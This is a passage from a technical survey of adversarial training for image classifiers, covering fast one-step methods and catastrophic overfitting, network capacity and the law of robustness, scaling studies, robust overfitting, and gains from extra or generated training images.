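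Wong and colleagues wondered why free training worked when FGSM training didn't. Free training starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which was computed for different images and is unlikely to be a good attack on the new ones. They guessed that the benefit came from starting anywhere other than the clean image, and tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Every network in the table had the same design and was tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

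| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, eight repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
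| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start can be just as effective as PGD. This holds against the MIT group's published 45.8%, but PGD training was 4.6 points better on the same network. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of Wong's FGSM model to 43.21% and that of the MIT model to 44.04%. This small gap also understates FGSM's disadvantage, because the two models differ in design and training schedule.

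FGSM training with a random start produced real robustness. On a small MNIST network, a complete verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust at ε = 0.1 after this training, and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training with a random start took 12 hours to match the robust accuracy that free training reached in 52 hours.

In the paper, training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy with the faster attack took six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of the speed-up came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes through the data. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the faster attack itself made training about three times faster.

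### Catastrophic overfitting

The table's two 0.0% rows are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which a fairly robust network suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights at short intervals. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training set, and the fall took only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, which means the training attack's direction had become unrelated to PGD's. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to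 86%, so even testing with that attack did not reveal the problem.

Wong and colleagues thought the cause was too little variety in the training examples. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel to the edge of its range, so the network can learn to resist only those extreme values. A step of 2ε from a random start has the same result, because it is long enough to carry every pixel to the edge. With a step of 1.25ε, only about 62% of pixels reach the edge and the rest stop short of it. When the researchers attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations also tended to lie between the extremes.

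Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern when they varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy was very low at some sizes, such as 2/255, and unexpectedly high at others, such as 6/255. They called this epsilon overfitting.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. This is close to the label-leaking explanation, with the perturbation as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, though this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

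Pan's experiments help explain why the network doesn't recover. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a still-robust running average of the weights from earlier in training, and tested points on the straight line between them. The FGSM training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, but the collapsed end had lost 69% to 77% of the robustness. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. This doesn't explain why the weights drift away, or why only some runs collapse. Adding measurements to the code changed the random numbers used in training, and that was enough to change which runs collapsed.

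### Remedies at larger ε

A random start does not always prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed GradAlign, which penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random nearby point. If the gradient has the same direction throughout the perturbation set, one long step reaches the same point as many short ones. The penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than FGSM training.

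N-FGSM, a method from 2022, uses more noise instead. Each pixel starts up to 2ε from its original value and then takes a step of ε, and the trainer doesn't clip the result back to the ε limit. This adds almost no computation. Its developers compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, training and testing each network at the same ε. These are the accuracies under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over three runs:

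| Training | Cost relative to FGSM | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 1.5 | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5.5 | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

At smaller ε, plain FGSM worked without a fix, as the MIT group had suggested. At ε = 2/255 it reached 79.4%, compared with 79.5% for ten-step PGD, and at ε = 6/255 it reached 56.3%, compared with 58.9%.

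GradAlign's success suggests that lack of variety alone doesn't cause the collapse. GradAlign trains on FGSM examples in which every pixel still changes by ε, but it keeps the loss close enough to linear for the attack to work. Both GradAlign and N-FGSM can need retuning. On a wider network, GradAlign's standard settings led to collapse on CIFAR-100 at several values of ε, and N-FGSM needed twice as much noise on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255.

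### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Fast methods are hard to compare because their developers use different networks and schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them under one protocol and ran each three times. The table shows the accuracy of some of these methods under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training.

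| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

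Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. That version can come from before a collapse. The fast methods also used averaged weights, so the last row is the fair comparison. In that comparison, LIET scores within half a point of PGD on every dataset and takes well under half the time.

This doesn't show that one step is as good as many. LIET and NuAT also change the training loss, and PGD training might improve with the same changes. N-FGSM, which changes only the attack, is 2.7 points behind PGD on CIFAR-10.

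The newest methods have nearly closed the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm used by the one-step attack and needs only 2% more computation than FGSM training. The method reached 49.6% on the same benchmark when combined with a noisy start and an extra consistency term.

Pan's 2026 method tests the network against ten-step PGD after every pass through the training set. If accuracy on this test has dropped more than eight points below its best, the trainer replaces the weights with their running average. Without these resets, half the training runs collapsed. With them, four runs on CIFAR-10 took about half as long as PGD training with averaged weights and reached a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD.

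The timing of the reset matters a lot. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one pass later and left the network at 7.9%. Only one of the four main runs needed resets, so there is still little evidence that they are reliable. Pan also saw one collapse that didn't show up on the held-out images.

Fast methods that work on the usual datasets may not work on others. Teymourian and colleagues tested several on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where a model trained with N-FGSM had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.5%. SORA compares the gradients before and after the attack step, and the weight update already nearly provides the second one. If the two differ, the loss is curved, and SORA shortens the steps for the next batch. It used the longest allowed step almost throughout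 training on CIFAR-10, but kept adjusting the step length on PathMNIST. The researchers also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on both datasets.

### Do more steps help?

In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained the MIT group's MNIST design with between one and 128 PGD steps, using longer steps when there were fewer of them. Four steps were too few, because the resulting network had 99.98% accuracy under its own four-step attack but only 54.2% on examples made by running the same attack on another network, a sign of gradient masking. Eight steps were enough, since networks trained with eight and 128 steps both kept about 89% to 91% accuracy under attack.

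The attack can also be somewhat out of date. Bhat and colleagues trained on examples computed for weights up to 32 updates old and still got about 90% robust accuracy. At 64 updates, accuracy fell to about 5%, and the network and the attack began to cycle, each changing in response to the other.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, going from two steps to ten added 1.7 points of robust accuracy in the N-FGSM developers' comparison, and doubling BETA's ten steps added about one, with some loss of clean accuracy. Restarts seem unnecessary in training because, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out, PGD starts from a new random point each time training returns to an image.

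The 2017 advice was therefore too strict. A training attack must be strong enough that the network can't lower its training loss just by making the attack fail, but it doesn't need to find the worst case. About eight to ten PGD steps have been enough at the usual values of ε. One step can come close if the trainer adds noise or a suitable penalty and regularly checks the network with a stronger attack. Using few steps becomes riskier as ε grows. At 16/255, even two-step PGD training collapsed in some runs, while ten steps still worked.

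## Do robust networks need more capacity?

Even with a perfect attack, a trainer can lower the worst-case loss only as far as the network's design allows. Mądry and colleagues argued that this limit matters far more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Capacity is how complicated a function a network can represent, and researchers usually measure it roughly by width, depth or number of weights.

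### Separating points and separating boxes

The argument for more capacity is geometric. An ordinary classifier only has to put each data point on the right side of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. A robust classifier must also keep the whole ℓ∞ ball around each point (a square in two dimensions) on that side.

Suppose one class contains the points (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the other contains (3, 1). The straight line y = x − 1 separates them. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary can't be a straight line because (2, 2), a corner of the second class's square, lies halfway between (1, 1) and (3, 3), which are corners of the first class's squares. A classifier with a bent boundary works, for example one that assigns a point to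 the second class only if x is above 1.5 and y is below 2.5.

The original line still separates the squares for any ε below 0.5, so the extra complexity depends on ε and on how close the classes are. A robust boundary can be more complicated than an ordinary one, but this argument doesn't measure how much more complicated it is for real images.

### The 2017 experiments

On MNIST, the MIT group started with a tiny network of about 13,000 weights, with two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They then repeatedly doubled the width of every layer, which roughly quadrupled the number of weights each time. After four doublings, the network had about three million weights, and this is the size they used for their main results.

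The small networks trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same designs accurate. A constant answer is reasonable for a network that can't do better, because assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of 2.3 under any attack, while the loss of an accurate but fragile network can reach the tens.

On CIFAR-10, the group compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. The attack in the last column is 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

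| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points under ordinary training and by 7.9 under PGD training, so adversarial training benefited more from the extra capacity. But robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points under PGD training. The wide PGD-trained network's correct answers on clean images were also slightly easier to overturn: PGD changed about 48% of them to wrong answers, compared with about 45% for the narrower PGD-trained network.

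Mądry and colleagues also reported that wider networks resist transferred attacks better. When they attacked each PGD-trained network with examples made on a second copy of it, the standard network classified 57.7% of images correctly and the wide one 64.2%. Most of that difference also comes from clean accuracy, since both networks kept about 73% of their correct answers under attack.

The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew, which shows that larger networks can fit adversarial examples more closely, as the geometric argument predicts.

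### Collapses that better training prevents

A network that always gives the same answer may be too small to do better, or training may have failed to find better weights. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that failed training is often the cause.

Liu and colleagues proved that for a linear model, once ε is large enough, the worst-case loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which makes the model give the same scores for every input. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but these usually start with small weights, so their first outputs barely depend on the image either. They also tracked the first 2,000 updates of training on CIFAR-10 at several values of ε. At larger values, the gradients were smaller and the weights moved less, so the networks took longer to leave this poor starting point.

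ReLU units can make this permanent. A unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every training image. No small change to the image affects it, so adversarial training tends to favour dead units. If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive no information about the image and the earlier layers receive no gradient, so the network stays constant. Narrow layers are at much greater risk. If half of all units died at random, a layer of two units would die completely about one time in four, and a layer of 32 about one time in four billion.

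Liu and colleagues' remedy was to start training with ε at zero and raise it gradually to its target. They tested this on MNIST networks of the same design as the MIT group's, at the harder setting of ε = 0.4. Networks two and four times as wide as the MIT group's smallest failed to train when ε was 0.4 from the start, but Liu and colleagues reported that the same small networks gave competitive results when ε was raised gradually. These networks evidently had enough capacity, although the MIT group's smallest network from 2017 may still have been too small.

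Other evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues noted that removing weights from large networks can produce small robust ones. The MIT group's robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, so a much narrower first layer could have worked nearly as well. Sharma and Chen's full-size MNIST network had also collapsed at ε = 0.4, but Liu and colleagues trained a network with the same layer sizes at that ε and reached 98.4% accuracy on clean images and 91.4% under PGD, even without the gradual increase.

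The gradual increase helped larger networks less. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 42.7% to 44.3%. Poor optimization is therefore a good explanation for the collapse of small networks, but it explains few of the errors larger networks make under attack.

The same experiments show why the number of weights is an unreliable measure of capacity. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 had fewer weights than their VGG network, an older design without shortcuts between layers. Yet with ε held constant, ResNet-18 was 81.4% accurate on clean images and 45.0% accurate under PGD, compared with 71.8% and 43.8% for VGG.

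### Wider networks with a better-balanced loss

Widening networks improved robustness only slightly in 2017, which left open whether width helps robustness at all. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separated the two conditions for an image to count as robust: the network must classify the clean image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change its answer. They called the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. This share includes misclassified images if the answer stays the same, so a constant classifier has a stability of 100%.

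They also split the training loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss on the clean image} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{increase in loss caused by the attack}$$

PGD adversarial training corresponds to λ = 1, and a larger λ puts more weight on stability. The researchers trained 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD. These are averages over three runs:

| Width | Clean accuracy, λ = 1 | Stability, λ = 1 | Robust accuracy, λ = 1 | Robust accuracy, best λ |
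|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 62.2% | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 1, the tenfold increase in width raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, the same gain as in 2017, and the widest network did slightly worse than the middle one. Stability fell with width. But the best λ rose with width, from 1.25 for the narrowest network to 1.75 for the middle one and 2 for the widest. With those values, the tenfold increase in width raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points. The 2017 comparison used the same loss for both networks, so it probably understated the benefit of capacity.

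Researchers often choose λ on a small network, where each run takes less compute, and then reuse it on a large one. Wu and colleagues showed that this leaves the large network less robust than it could be. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Increasing λ automatically with width raised the widest network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size. Because the gain appears under AutoAttack, it is not just an effect of gradient masking.

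To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues also proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most proportional to the square root of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide could have a gradient about three times as large. This is only an upper limit, and wider networks may not reach it. The proof also assumes that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, because the largest gradients they found near the training images during training did grow with width.

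### Tasks where simple classifiers can't be robust

The geometric argument doesn't establish how much more complicated a robust classifier might have to be. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks where a robust classifier provably has to be more complicated than a standard one.

In one task, the label is +1 or −1, and each input independently equals the label with 51% probability and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 inputs, their sum averages 2,000 times the label and has a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum almost always matches the label. But an attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier gets at least a fixed share of attacked inputs wrong, however many inputs there are. A classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, because the attacker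 can lower a 1 only to 0.5. The MIT group's MNIST network learned thresholds that work similarly.

Rounding is a small addition, but another of Nakkiran's tasks requires a much larger one. The input contains a string of n bits and one extra number, and the label is a function g of the bits. The extra number is 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so an ordinary classifier can read it and ignore the bits. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can erase this difference, so a robust classifier has to compute g. Nakkiran chose a g so difficult that no program can do much better than guessing unless its running time grows exponentially with n.

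Nakkiran acknowledged that a function this difficult is unlikely to occur in nature. A milder version, in which g is merely too complicated for networks of the size in use, is more plausible. The tasks show that a lack of capacity could make robust training fall short even with unlimited data and computing time, but not that it does so for photographs, where a shortage of data or a weak training method could have the same effect.

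### How many weights a smooth fit needs

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) used the amount of data to derive how many weights a robust network needs. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. If the output for an image is 1 and the classification changes at 0, an attacker needs a perturbation of size at least 1/L.

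Their result applies to networks with p weights that fit n training examples with d inputs each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, such a network must satisfy

$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n weights can be enough to fit n training examples, but the network's Lipschitz constant L must then be at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. For an MNIST image, √d is 28. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd weights.

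The proof starts with random labels, each +1 or −1, and a single function with Lipschitz constant L. When the input dimension d is large, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it outputs at least one of the two labels on at most about an e^(−d/L²) share of them. The probability that it matches all n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). Networks with p weights of moderate size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of matching the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

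This count is close to the best possible, because a function can store all n inputs and their labels in n(d + 1) numbers and place a smooth bump of the right height at each input.

The law rests on three assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have it, and the proof also covers mixtures of such distributions.
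- The weights are not astronomically large.
- The labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than anyone could by knowing the true pattern alone.

In a comparison they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke checked the law against the 2017 MNIST experiments. They read the MIT group's plot as showing a jump in robust accuracy from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million, far more than the number of weights in even the group's main network. But the pixels of a digit don't vary independently. If the images have an effective dimension of only 15 to 150, the law requires about one to ten million weights. That is closer to the size of the networks that worked, though much of the agreement comes from the choice of effective dimension.

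The same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion weights for ImageNet, but the networks researchers had trained robustly on it had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet classifiers might not exist yet because networks were too small. The estimate is a weak basis for a forecast because the law concerns smoothness in the ℓ2 norm and the fit to training data, whereas the MIT group measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images. Bubeck and Sellke also pointed out that the law doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise in the labels.

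The requirement also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data, about n weights may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing link between fitting the training data and robustness on new data. It proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy training labels too closely has a higher worst-case loss on new data than on the training data, and from this derives a lower bound on L that grows like n^(1/d) for any data distribution. The bound doesn't involve the number of weights, and for MNIST n^(1/d) is only 1.01, so it hardly constrains L.

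### Scaling up

In practice, larger networks have usually been more robust. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille that robust accuracy kept rising with network size after the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks had levelled off. Bubeck and Sellke wrote that, in several experimental papers, increasing network size consistently helped robust accuracy more than it typically helps clean accuracy.

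Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much size is worth compared with other uses of the same computation. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from image generators. Then they fitted the loss under attack with a formula that researchers had used for language models:

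$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants, some of which depend on the quality of the artificial images. Enlarging the network shrinks only the first term. Once that term is small compared with the second, adding images helps more.

With good artificial images, it is best to increase the number of weights and the number of images at about the same rate, so ten times the computation means about three times as many of each. With poor images, more of the computation should go into the network, because extra images add less.

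By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.6%. At that budget, robust accuracy fell as they made the network larger. By their formula, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

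Their best network, trained on 500 million images with far more computation, reached 73.7%. It had fewer weights than training images, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's law would require billions of weights to fit that many images smoothly. The network probably doesn't fit its training labels closely enough for the law to apply, so a network can be fairly robust without nd weights if it is trained on plenty of data.

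Architecture also makes some difference at a fixed size. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that raised the 267-million-weight network's accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07% by modifying its design. They gained more by shrinking the network and adding images.

The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, and that reaching this accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their results. It also covers only one family of networks on one dataset of small images.

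They found some independent support for a limit near 90% in the test images. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of those images. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, the three team members averaged 90.5% on the whole set. The team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of them clearly showed a different one. More capacity would not make the original labels right for those images. But removing all 727 from the test raises the network's accuracy only to 79.5%, so most of its errors are on images that people can still recognize.

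## Why does robust accuracy on new images lag, and how far has it risen?

A large enough network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. The min-max formula averages the worst-case loss over every image the data distribution can produce, but training uses only a sample. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tracked the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks on training and test images. On MNIST the two accuracies stayed close, and the network reached about 90% on test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. It still classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so the failure was mostly specific to attacks.

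### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even in a very simple problem. Each input is a vector of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The average input for a label is yθ*, where θ* is an unknown vector with Euclidean norm √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. Each input is this average plus Gaussian noise in every entry, with a standard deviation σ that grows like d^(1/4).

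Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner who sees one example x with label y can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the signal adds up over the entries. The margin on a new input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower that margin by 0.5 times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Noise makes the norm about 40,700, so the margin falls by about 20,300 and nearly every answer flips. If the weights equaled θ*, the norm would be only 10,000, so the attack would lower the margin by 5,000 and the classifier would still be right almost every time. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and the norm to about 11,700, which is low enough to resist the attack.

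With n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n, so the attack lowers the margin by roughly εdσ/√n. This drop is less than the average margin of d if n is greater than about ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d, the number of examples needed for a fixed ε also grows like √d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of almost 50% or more under attack, which is little or no better than always giving the same answer. So few examples reveal so little about each entry of θ* that the attacker can cancel what the algorithm learned by shifting the matching entry of the input by ε.

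The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on what the inputs look like. In another of their problems, every input coordinate is +1 or −1, as in the task that Nakkiran later used. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no more than ordinary learning does. Adding a thresholding step to MNIST networks by hand also reduced the number of training images they needed to become robust.

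The theorem suggests that extra images should help robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy, a prediction that others could test. It doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is too small, because photographs are not Gaussian noise around two averages.

### Robust overfitting

Some of the gap comes from training for too long. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they have memorized the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that PGD-trained networks don't. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

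| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. Choosing that point on the test images would be cheating, so Rice and colleagues chose it on 1,000 training images they had set aside. On a ResNet-18, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they chose on the test images. They also tried penalizing large weights, blanking out random patches of each image, and blending pairs of images. Training to the end with these methods gave lower robust accuracy, between 44.8% and 51.2%.

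This result changed the standing of several newer methods. TRADES, for example, reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which people regarded as a substantial advance, but the figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same attack. The two published networks are also nearly level under AutoAttack, at 53.42% for early-stopped PGD and 53.08% for TRADES, although the PGD network is twice as wide and was tested at a slightly larger ε.

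Changes to the training method have added only a little since then. The best RobustBench entry that uses no extra photographs or generated images reaches 58.09% with the same design as that early-stopped network. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% for a 2020 method that also perturbs the weights during training and 49.40% for a 2023 method.

The cause of robust overfitting is still unclear. Robey and colleagues attributed it to the mismatch between raising the loss and causing errors, because their alternative attack nearly eliminated the overfitting. Too much capacity is an unlikely cause, since Rice and colleagues found that networks of every width overfitted but wider ones were more robust, both at their best point in training and at the end.

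### Extra photographs

In the Gaussian problem, only one example needs a label. The classifier built from it is almost always right on clean inputs, so it can label the next 25 examples, and their average gives a robust classifier. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the same approach works on photographs.

The researchers took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a small, hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and picked the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten. An ordinary classifier then labelled these 500,000 images, and they trained a robust network on them together with CIFAR-10's original 50,000 training images.

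The network reached 59.53% under AutoAttack, about six points more than TRADES and early-stopped PGD training reached without the extra images. In ordinary training, the same images raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The theorem predicted this difference. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), published the same month, also used unlabelled images from the collection, and its network reached 56.03%.

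The extra images have to resemble the originals. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a new selection of 500,000 images improved robust accuracy by 0.71 points over Carmon's selection, but using a million brought no further gain. Images lower in the ranking were less likely to show one of the ten classes.

### Generated images

Image generators removed the need for outside photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generators trained only on the original CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier can label the generated images, and with 100 million of them, robust accuracy rose to 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image in small steps, and reached 70.69%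 with 50 million images.

These networks share a design, so a comparison between them mostly reflects the images and training details:

| Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

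A generator trained on the same 50,000 images can raise robust accuracy even though it adds no new information. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then learns from its output. If CIFAR-10 had been too small in the sense of their theorem, generated images could not have helped. The 2018 gap must therefore have come partly from the training method, which let the network memorize how to resist attacks on a fixed set of images.

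The generated images don't even need to look real. Random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution also improved robustness somewhat. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generated images to help:

- The ordinary classifier that labels them is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces images that happen to fool that classifier.
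- It produces realistic images often enough.

Diffusion models can also help when the classifier is trained to match its internal representations to theirs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements across datasets with this method.

### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

PGD adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the MIT group's CIFAR-10 model by about eight points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. They used an artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, a kind that Tramèr and Boneh later extended to several norms.

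Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the sum of the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker can reverse the weak features but can't change the strong one. A classifier that uses only the weak features is 99.9% accurate on clean data and close to 0% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both.

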